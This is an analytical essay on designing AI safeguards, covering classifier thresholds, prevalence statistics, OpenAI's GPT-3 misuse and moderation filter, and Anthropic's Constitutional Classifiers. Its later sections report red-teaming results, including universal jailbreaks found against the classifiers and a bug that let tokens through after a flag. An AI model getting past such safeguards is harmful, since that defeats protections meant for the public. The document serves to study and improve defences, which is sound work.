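# Which AI safeguards can only be designed after observing real use

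## What a safeguard needs to know, and where the knowledge can come from

A safeguard is any measure that stops, limits or detects harm from an AI model. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a second, smaller system that reads each request and answer and blocks some of them, or staff who investigate suspicious accounts and close them. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards more narrowly, as only technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The broader definition used here also covers measures against harms that nobody intends, such as a chatbot going along with the delusions of a person in crisis.

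Developers build many safeguards before they release a model, but they often say that others have to wait until people are using it. OpenAI treats learning from release as a principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*, and in *Language model safety and misuse* it says it learned far more from release than it could have from research alone. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a newer version of the claim, based on staff use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff back in.

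Whether a safeguard really had to wait depends on which part of it one has in mind, and on what exactly was missing beforehand.

### The four parts

A safeguard needs a rule that defines what is not allowed, a detector that recognises it, a threshold that sets how readily to act, and a response.

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has examples of all four. The rule is Anthropic's Usage Policy, which the company stress-tests with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety. Classifiers, automated systems that label a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed, do much of the detection. A classifier typically gives each text a score and acts when the score is above a threshold. Anthropic refers to the threshold only indirectly, when it says that the classifiers must limit "enforcement on benign content".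 Its responses range from adding instructions that steer the model's answer to issuing warnings and, in severe cases, closing accounts. Another possible response is the fallback, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as a switch to a less capable model after a biology question.

Any threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, and false negatives, which are harmful requests that it lets through. For a given detector, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Refusal calibration means adjusting a model and its classifiers to keep both kinds of mistake low.

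The rule and the detector are easy to confuse because traditional classifiers contain the rule only implicitly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people usually label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the policy from the labels without seeing its text. If the company changes the policy, it has to retrain the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as an input, along with the content, and reason about whether the content breaks it, so a developer can revise the rule without collecting new examples. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and says that it often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks in production.

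With models that can apply a written policy, people can write a rule at the start and edit it soon after. Conveying that rule once took thousands of labelled examples. However, OpenAI still finds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models.

### Sources of knowledge

The easiest source is reasoning, with help from people who know the subject. It helps most with designing the rule and the response. A psychiatrist can describe a good answer to a suicidal person without reading any chat logs, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians gave OpenAI this and related kinds of help. Experts can still disagree about what makes a good response, and clinicians who judged the same answers agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Clinicians also can't know from their training how often such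 conversations happen on ChatGPT.

When developers lack examples from users, they can also use synthetic data, which are examples written by a model. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had trouble finding public examples of text about self-harm, so it had GPT-3 write some from templates that varied the narrator, setting and style. OpenAI used these to train the first version of a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also relied on synthetic data, generated from a constitution, the written rules that tell a classifier which content to allow. To get examples of attacks, developers can use red-teaming, in which they hire or invite people to look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

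All of this helps the detector, but it provides very little information about how often the problem will occur in real use. A red-teamer who breaks a filter in one afternoon has shown that the hole exists, but we still don't know how many users will ever try it. OpenAI likewise warns that the error rates in its own tests for conversations with people in distress do not represent average traffic, because it picks the examples for their difficulty.

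Frequencies come from usage data (also called "production traffic"), the records of what people ask a released AI product and how it answers. The data can come from a different product than the one the safeguard will protect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted the failures. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still informative predictions. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

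Borrowed data can mislead, as Markov and colleagues found when models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic. Real requests were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate, while the public datasets held short texts, many of them from Wikipedia or Twitter. This is good reason to distrust data that differs so much from real traffic, but perhaps a weaker reason to distrust chat logs such as WildChat, which resemble a chatbot's traffic far more closely than tweets do.

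The remaining source is the product itself. A developer can learn from it before letting a safeguard affect users by using shadow deployment, in which the safeguard runs on live traffic and only records what it would have done. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way and found that it flagged 0.05% of traffic. Developers also receive information other than chat records after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists data from the applications that other firms build on a model, and reports of incidents and their impact. An incident report may include what a person did after the conversation ended, which a chat log cannot.

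### What "only after observing use" can mean

When developers say they could design a safeguard only after observing real use, they may mean any of three things, and whether the claim is true depends on which one they mean.

People who say a safeguard could only be designed after observing use may mean that the fact it depends on did not exist until people used the product. Habits, for example, form through use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Some attacks also emerge only through use, since people develop new jailbreaks in response to the safeguards they meet. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly for that reason. But "use" can be much smaller than a public launch. The new failures of OpenAI's long-task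 model appeared when a limited group of staff used it.

In other cases, the fact already existed but the developer didn't have it. For example, a company with a popular chatbot can use its logs to count the share of conversations that concern health. A newcomer has no such logs, but it could get a fair estimate from a public dataset, a partner or a competitor willing to publish the figure, so it would be wrong to say that only release can reveal the share.

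The last possibility is that the developer could have learned what it needed before release but judged this too slow or too costly. OpenAI says that gathering enough training examples for traditional classifiers "can be time-consuming and costly", which is surely right. It may be reasonable to stop testing at some point and release. But then the claim that the safeguard had to wait for real use is a claim about the developer's budget, and release shifts part of the burden of finding out onto users and anyone else the failures hurt.

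One way to tell whether a safeguard's design required observing real use is to imagine an investigator on the day before release, with ample time and money and permission to look anywhere. Observing use was necessary if even this investigator could not have found the answer, and merely convenient if the answer was in another company's logs or the developer's own testers could have produced it. The classification can change over time. Nobody could have known how the public would use a general-purpose chatbot before one existed, but several companies now have records of that use.

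### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test prompts and sees no failure. It is tempting to conclude that the failure rate is about zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 clean prompts, it is 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures over a billion conversations. A billion is a realistic number, since the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day.

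Drug regulators have long used the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, with no case of liver failure. The rule puts the upper limit on the rate at 1 in 1,000 patient-years. If 1 in 100,000 people develop liver failure each year without the drug, the trial has ruled out only rates more than a hundred times normal, so a drug that multiplied the risk by fifty could still pass.

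More testing shrinks the limit. Thirty million clean prompts would bring it down to 1 in 10 million, or 100 failures in a billion conversations. So where the only obstacle is the number of tests, the developer could get the missing fact by running more of them. It can also estimate some of it from fewer prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a prompt that draws a safe answer once may draw a harmful one on the thousandth try, which a clean result doesn't show. They estimated that probability for each test prompt, looked at how it rose among the riskiest prompts, and extrapolated the curve to larger numbers of prompts. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. These forecasts are crude, but far better than assuming a clean test means the model is safe.

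Neither extra prompts nor extrapolation can correct for a test set that doesn't resemble real use. The rule of three assumes that the test prompts are a random draw from the requests the model will meet, and Jones and colleagues likewise assume that tests and use come from the same distribution. Testing a model on thirty million prompts in formal English shows little about how it will respond to teenagers typing slang. To make the sample representative, a developer needs usage data, and data from an earlier product may be enough.

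### Rare harms and the threshold

The second calculation concerns prevalence, the share of all use that is of a given kind. Social media companies established the term in content moderation. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines it as the share of content views that go to content that breaks the rules, which Facebook measured by labelling a sample.

Suppose 200 of a million requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 198 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 17% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests instead, the false alarms rise to about 10,000 and about 2% of its flags are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than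 sick ones.

The table gives the share of flags that are right for a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | 0.1% of harmless requests flagged | 1% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all requests | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2,000 per million | 66% | 17% |
| 200 per million | 17% | 2% |

The top row shows what a developer sees on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, notes that precision (the share of flags that are right) on such a set is a poor guide to the wrong flags a moderator will face when harm is rare. It therefore also reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Those rates are high for chatbots. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and threatening hate in 0.017% (170 per million). In 2025 OpenAI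 estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Such numbers are hard to measure even for a company that has the logs. If 200 requests per million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only two on average. Counting a classifier's flags would overstate the problem about sixfold in the example above, where it raises about 1,198 flags for 200 harmful requests. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) belongs to a line of work that uses a model's scores to guide sampling, while keeping the odds of selection known so that the estimate stays unbiased. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods mature and users change their behaviour.

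The right threshold depends on how common harmful requests are. At 2,000 harmful requests per million, the better classifier blocks one harmless request for every two harmful ones. At 200 per million, the same classifier blocks five harmless requests for every harmful one. A developer who would accept the first ratio but not the second should raise the threshold if harmful requests turn out to be rarer than expected.

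The rate of false alarms also depends on what the harmless users are doing. Suppose a classifier for biological weapons wrongly flags one in ten harmless biology questions and no other harmless requests. If biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic, the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If biology makes up 10%, it flags 1%, and at 200 harmful requests per million, the share of flags that are correct drops from 17% to 2%. To choose the threshold, the developer has to know how many people come to the product with the ordinary questions that Anthropic mentions, about lab results, symptoms or a biology course, and an expert on weapons has no special insight into that number.

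However, usage data alone does not determine the threshold. Someone also has to decide how many blocked students are acceptable for each attacker stopped, which depends on how severe the harm is and what happens after a flag. Fifty false alarms for each real case would be far too many if every flag closed an account, but may be tolerable if a flag only sends the text for closer review. OpenAI uses this kind of review for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out content in the sensitive area and a slower reasoning model then reviews it.

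## OpenAI's GPT-3 service, 2020–2022: unexpected misuse and a filter trained on real traffic

GPT-3 is a language model that continues whatever text it receives. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API that let outside developers' software send text to the model and receive its output. Nine months later, more than 300 applications used the model, and it wrote about 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI published its predictions about misuse before opening the service and later described the misuse it found, so the two can be compared.

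### The misuse OpenAI expected

OpenAI had been listing possible misuses of its models since February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. It named misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It then released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months while its staff watched for abuse. They read forums where people organise disinformation campaigns and, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the largest version, it said some of this discussion concerned "high-volume/low-yield operations like spam and phishing".

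*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, assesses risk as computer security does, by considering both how likely a misuse is and how much damage it would do. Its list of possible misuses again includes misinformation, spam and phishing. The researchers did not think the danger was immediate. People with low or moderate skills had discussed GPT-2 while it was in the news, but the researchers found few experiments after that and no successful use. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The researchers also thought that unreliable output would hold propagandists back, because someone would have to read everything a disinformation bot wrote before it went out, even if only 1% of it was nonsense.

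At launch, OpenAI (2020) promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told Fortune (2020) that the company's rules prohibited spam and harassment.

Spam was therefore on OpenAI's lists from the start, but the company paid most attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group covertly spreads misleading content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company first built its guidelines and abuse-detection system around the risks it had predicted, which for GPT-3 included misleading political content.

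### The misuse it met

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI gave two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had failed to anticipate some of the misuse, and had anticipated some without expecting it to be so common. It didn't say whether each example was unforeseen or just more common than expected, and it gave no counts, so outsiders can't check how far off its predictions were.

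More is public about *AI Dungeon*, a game by the startup Latitude in which players type what their character does and a model writes what happens next. Simonite's (2021) WIRED story *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, also carried by the AI Incident Database, reports that OpenAI discovered in April 2021, through a new monitoring system, that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude turned on a filter so sensitive that players complained they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* blames the deadline, saying Latitude had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's own, which did not allow the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

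OpenAI could have decided without chat logs that a game must not write sexual scenes about children, but by AI Dungeon's account, it changed its content policy to prohibit such material only at this point. OpenAI later admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on it. It did need monitoring to learn that players were writing these scenes. Records of play would also have helped with the filter, because testing it on ordinary stories should have exposed the false alarms. Latitude had been running the game since December 2019, so it should have had little trouble finding such stories, but it was short of time.

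### The cap on output length

OpenAI designed one safeguard of this period entirely from a prediction. Because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, OpenAI saw long text as the main danger and capped the length of the model's output. Such a cap works without detecting misuse, but it limits legitimate users, such as novelists, as much as propagandists.

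OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer text with a small number of customers and found that restricting length had little effect on how often people broke its policies. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw more people to it, could be the greater risk.

OpenAI could have worked out some of this without a pilot. An advert for fake pills or a racist exchange fits into a few lines, so a cap on length stops neither. But OpenAI could not work out by reasoning whether longer outputs would bring further violations, so the pilot tested that.

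OpenAI did not publish the number of customers, the number of violations or the lengths it compared, so it is hard to judge how well the pilot tested the cap. If OpenAI chose customers it already trusted, they may have broken few rules whatever the length limit. A small group of known customers was also unlikely to include anyone running an influence operation, so the pilot provided little evidence about the threat that had motivated the cap. Still, OpenAI changed its mind about a safeguard based on use by a few customers, far fewer than a public launch would have involved.

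### Releasing in steps in order to learn

The pilot was part of a wider policy of giving a few people access, learning from what they did, and then letting in more. In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. The API would bring in revenue, let smaller companies use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and let OpenAI respond to misuse. Because the company could not predict what people would do with the model, it thought it safer to start with access it could withdraw and to widen that access over time.

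OpenAI began with a private beta and reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, citing progress with its safeguards. In the same announcement it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, but it hoped to allow some of this content as its filters improved. A broad ban like this can let a developer release before it has a good detector, but it also blocks some harmless uses.

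OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It wanted its safeguards to respond to the misuse it observed, "not just theories about what misuse might look like".

OpenAI has since attributed the policy to a change in how it expects AI to develop. It used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's apparent power warranted. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

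This argument holds only if each system is similar enough to the next for the lessons to carry over, and if the failures along the way are small enough to recover from. OpenAI accepts that these conditions may not always hold. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and says it may restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. The failures it learns from also harm people outside the company. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API, which is a reason to check how much of what it learned from release it could have learned beforehand.

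### What OpenAI could have predicted

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, give a method for judging how likely people are to misuse a system for a particular purpose. Josh Goldstein was at Georgetown University and Girish Sastry at OpenAI. The assessor first draws up a list of possible misuses and then takes each through three stages:

- **Plausibility:** can the system do this at all?
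- **Performance:** how well does it do it, compared with the tools that a bad actor already has?
- **Observed use:** do people do it in practice?

For the initial list, they suggest looking at past misuse of related technologies, among other sources. That would have immediately turned up spam. Adverts for dubious pills had been arriving by email since the 1990s, social media had spam too, and OpenAI had itself named spam in 2019 and again at launch.

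Racist role-play was a less obvious risk. The GPT-3 paper examines racial bias at length, but as a flaw in the model's writing. It also sorts threat actors by skill and resources, and someone who wants a racist story for private amusement doesn't fit well into those categories. But there was a precedent in 2016, when Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch after users goaded it into racist posts.

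A tester could have quickly established plausibility by asking GPT-3 for a miracle-cure advert and a racist dialogue. Performance takes more thought, but OpenAI's researchers already believed that 1% nonsense would limit the use of a disinformation bot. A spammer who sends a million messages and hopes for a few hundred replies can tolerate far more nonsense than that. The same reasoning that made influence operations look distant should therefore have led OpenAI to give spam a higher priority.

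The remaining question is how often people would do these things. Goldstein and Sastry treat frequency as a separate question within observed use, along with who misuses the system and in what form. OpenAI says it misjudged the frequency of some of the misuse it had anticipated. Its staff could not have measured this through their own testing, though records from elsewhere might have helped in part. *AI Dungeon* had been running on OpenAI's technology for six months before the API opened, so an investigator allowed to read its players' stories could probably have learned something about role-play. Figures on email spam would have been less useful, because OpenAI charged for the API and vetted its customers.

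Goldstein and Sastry regard such misjudgements as routine in security. One cause is what they call mirroring, where analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system the way they would. They give an example from the 1980s, when American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had been studying influence operations for years, which may have made them seem more likely than they were.

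But observed use can also mislead, because many misuses go undetected and may differ systematically from those that are caught. Goldstein and Sastry note that it is often hard to tell whether a single output belongs to an influence operation without knowing where it will appear. A racist fantasy is recognisable from the text alone, but a propagandist's post can look like anyone's political opinion. OpenAI's hundreds of cases therefore don't show that influence operations were rare on GPT-3, since they may have been harder to catch.

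Misuse also changes as models improve. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described a covert influence operation in which a group of accounts, probably from China, used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and write posts criticising US data centres. OpenAI had been right to expect such operations, but its emphasis on them in 2020 was a poor guide to the misuse it dealt with first.

### Building a filter from traffic

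OpenAI could have written rules against spam and racist content before launch. Recognising harmful content automatically was harder, and there is much better evidence that real use mattered for this. Markov and colleagues describe the classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that OpenAI made the classifier available to all developers as the Moderation endpoint in August 2022.

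The main difficulty was that harmful examples were rare. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%, so someone reading prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 to find one about self-harm and nearly 6,000 to find one hateful threat. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the examples that people label for the next version.

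Each round began with a large random sample of traffic. OpenAI masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. It then chose texts for labelling in three ways. It chose some at random, so that part of the training data kept the same mix as real use. It chose others because they scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful. It chose the rest because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a human label would improve it most.

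OpenAI pooled these texts and adjusted the mix using metadata, the information attached to each text. It weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a source with a hundred times as many texts as another would get only ten times the weight. This kept the largest sources from dominating the mix.

People then labelled the texts, and OpenAI met with them regularly to discuss borderline cases and clarify the instructions. Checking a random sample of their work would have revealed little, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would almost always be right. For each category, auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had rated as probably harmful. OpenAI also searched for wrong labels by splitting the training set in two, training a model on each half, and looking for labels in the other half that differed from the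 model's predictions. It then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

Markov and colleagues tested active learning over three rounds, starting with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and OpenAI chose about 2,000 of them to label. When OpenAI chose at random, 3.4% of the chosen texts were harmful in some way, compared with about 40% when it used active learning. The share of hateful threats rose 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%, so a batch of 2,000 held about 13 instead of fewer than one. Markov and colleagues report that finding more of these examples improved the classifier's performance on rare categories by up to ten times.

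They measure performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it summarises the classifier over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that guesses scores about the share of harmful texts in the test, which is close to zero for rare categories.

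The table shows how three versions of the classifier did on real traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled examples from traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped most where OpenAI knew what the classifier was getting wrong. Earlier versions of the classifier had marked the phrase "black women" as hateful. OpenAI wrote templates that called something selfish or foolish, and filled them in with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The classifier could learn from these pairs that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful on its own. But the synthetic examples barely improved detection of self-harm and worsened detection of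 graphic violence. Real examples improved detection in all eight categories that OpenAI tested.

The comparison is somewhat biased against synthetic data, because the last classifier also had 60,000 more examples than the one before it, and OpenAI did not try adding 60,000 more synthetic ones. In a related experiment, it generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones, and assumed that each text was harmful or harmless according to what the prompt had asked for. Some of these labels were wrong, and adding the examples made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that the errors hurt because they already had plenty of good data, whereas earlier studies that found a benefit had started with very few labels. The number of examples alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the real ones helped so much.

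Unlabelled traffic also helped. In another experiment, OpenAI used 100,000 unlabelled texts from its service to train a classifier to represent public text and text from the service in similar ways, so that what it learned from one would carry over to the other. This raised the score for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281, a much larger gain than the 69,000 synthetic examples gave. For hate, it helped less than the synthetic examples did. OpenAI seems to have lacked, in part, a large collection of the things people typed into GPT-3. It probably could not have found one elsewhere in 2022, because no public set of chatbot conversations as large as WildChat existed yet.

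### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

A developer building such a filter now can start with a general model that can already recognise hate or self-harm. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised filters on the market with general models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught 86.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised filter, Nvidia's NeMo, caught 79.5% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. GPT-4 had no special training for this task, and much stronger models have come out since.

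A false-positive rate of 1.5% is still high for a filter on live traffic. If 200 in every million requests were harmful, only about 1% of the requests GPT-4 flagged would actually be harmful. The false-positive rate could be higher or lower on real traffic, because Mariaccia and colleagues used 990 test prompts and jailbreak variants of them. They also had no access to the filters that the large AI companies use internally.

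The evidence for models that read a written policy has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that both sizes of the model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9% on the moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI built that set from web pages and model-written text because it could not share its users' prompts. OpenAI recommends these models for new or changing harms, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. A company on the day of release is roughly in that position. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that the company would have to accept a slower and more expensive filter. It would also have to write a clear policy, and OpenAI says that developers find defining the harmful content one of the hardest parts.

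Synthetic training data has improved as well. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, used 74 open models to generate training data for the filters in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which detect attacks on AI agents, such as attempts to steal data or run malicious code. All four filters scored at least 94% F1 on Ant Group's own tests, which it made in much the same way as the training data but with different templates. The largest filter scored 91.3% on examples adapted from five outside datasets, which suggests that most of its performance carries over to other data. None of the tests used live traffic, and harmful examples made up about half of Ant Group's own tests and two-thirds of the outside one.

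JPMorgan did test its filters on real requests. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes one filter that catches prompt injection (attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions) in a search engine for financial reports, and another that catches off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot. To produce training data, one model wrote harmful examples, and a second tried to distinguish them from real queries and explained how it did so. The researchers used these explanations to revise the first model's instructions until the fakes were more convincing. They then trained small models on the resulting examples and tested them only on real queries that people had labelled.

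The small model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.92 on prompt injection, while GPT-5.2, working from a written prompt, scored 0.73. On off-topic questions, the small model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. The off-topic result is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that let everything through would have scored about 0.44. Both tests were small, with 114 unsafe queries in one and 46 in the other. Another model had also written GPT-5.2's instructions, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. The quality of the synthetic data clearly made a difference. When Lakara and colleagues generated the examples in a single pass, without revisions, the small model's scores fell to 0.86 and 0.45.

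All of the harmful training examples in *Fence* were synthetic, but the harmless ones were real queries from JPMorgan's logs, which showed the filters what ordinary customers ask. The search engine's filter needed 500 of these queries and the chatbot's needed 250, whereas Markov and colleagues had used 60,000 labelled texts from traffic. The numbers are not directly comparable because the bank's filtering tasks are much narrower than general moderation. Because the harmful examples were synthetic, JPMorgan could train a filter against attacks without waiting for anyone to attack its products.

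## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters trained on written rules

OpenAI's moderation filter became much better once it was trained on real traffic. Anthropic later built a filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained it without customers' conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic put such classifiers into service in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared this level of protection when its latest model did not require it, because it expected that an upcoming model might.

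Waiting for real misuse would have been a bad way to learn. Very few people try to build such weapons, so even a huge set of logs would contain few real examples, and any successful attempt could be a disaster.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They reasoned that a beginner would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. They used a simple calculation to show why even partial protection helps. In their example, a process has 50 steps, and a beginner with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. They assumed that with the classifiers, the beginner gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and that half the detail gives a 50% chance of success.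 The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and 0.77⁵⁰ is about 2 in a million. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a beginner could ask again after a failed step.

### The rule

The constitution has one section on harmful content and one on harmless content. In a version that covered only chemical weapons, the harmful section listed activities such as acquiring or producing the most dangerous chemicals. The researchers did not need chatbot users to write this section, because they took their definition of those chemicals from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty from the 1990s, and three of them supplied expertise on the areas of harm.

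The harmless half covers subjects such as school chemistry, cooking, cosmetics and water purification. It also covers other crimes, such as phishing, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons. Classifiers trained without the harmless half caught far fewer jailbreaks. A classifier that doesn't distinguish a school experiment from a weapon gives both a high score, so any threshold high enough to allow the experiment also allows attacks.

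Usage data helps more with the harmless half of the rule, because a weapons expert knows what to forbid but nobody can list every ordinary reason for asking about chemicals. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless half and retraining. A developer can find such topics in exam questions or public chat logs, though its own users will probably raise some that nobody had thought of.

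### The detector

The researchers turned the rules into training data by giving them to a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also got ordinary harmless text from contractors.

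Anthropic used this material to train two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer halfway. When Anthropic tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a Claude model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

This is a much better result than OpenAI got in 2022, when synthetic data barely improved its detection of self-harm. Most of the gap is probably because the models that write the examples had improved greatly, and because it is easier to define help with a chemical weapon than to cover all the ways people talk about hurting themselves. But Anthropic had also written the attacks in this test, so it needed other people to try to get past the classifiers.

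### Paid attackers in place of real ones

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count.

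In February 2025 Anthropic ran a seven-day public demonstration of the classifiers, in which people tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

In some ways these people had an easier task than real attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and then fixed the weakness.

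In other ways, the test was too easy for the classifiers to pass. Participants in the first programme earned money once they had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. In many of the best reports, participants exploited Anthropic's scoring of the answers instead of defeating the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that bounty participants failed to break a later version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and automated tools. So paid attackers may fail only because they have too little time or skill.

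By paying attackers, Anthropic learned most of what it needed to know for the detector, including about some failures unrelated to the classifiers. One report in the first programme looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

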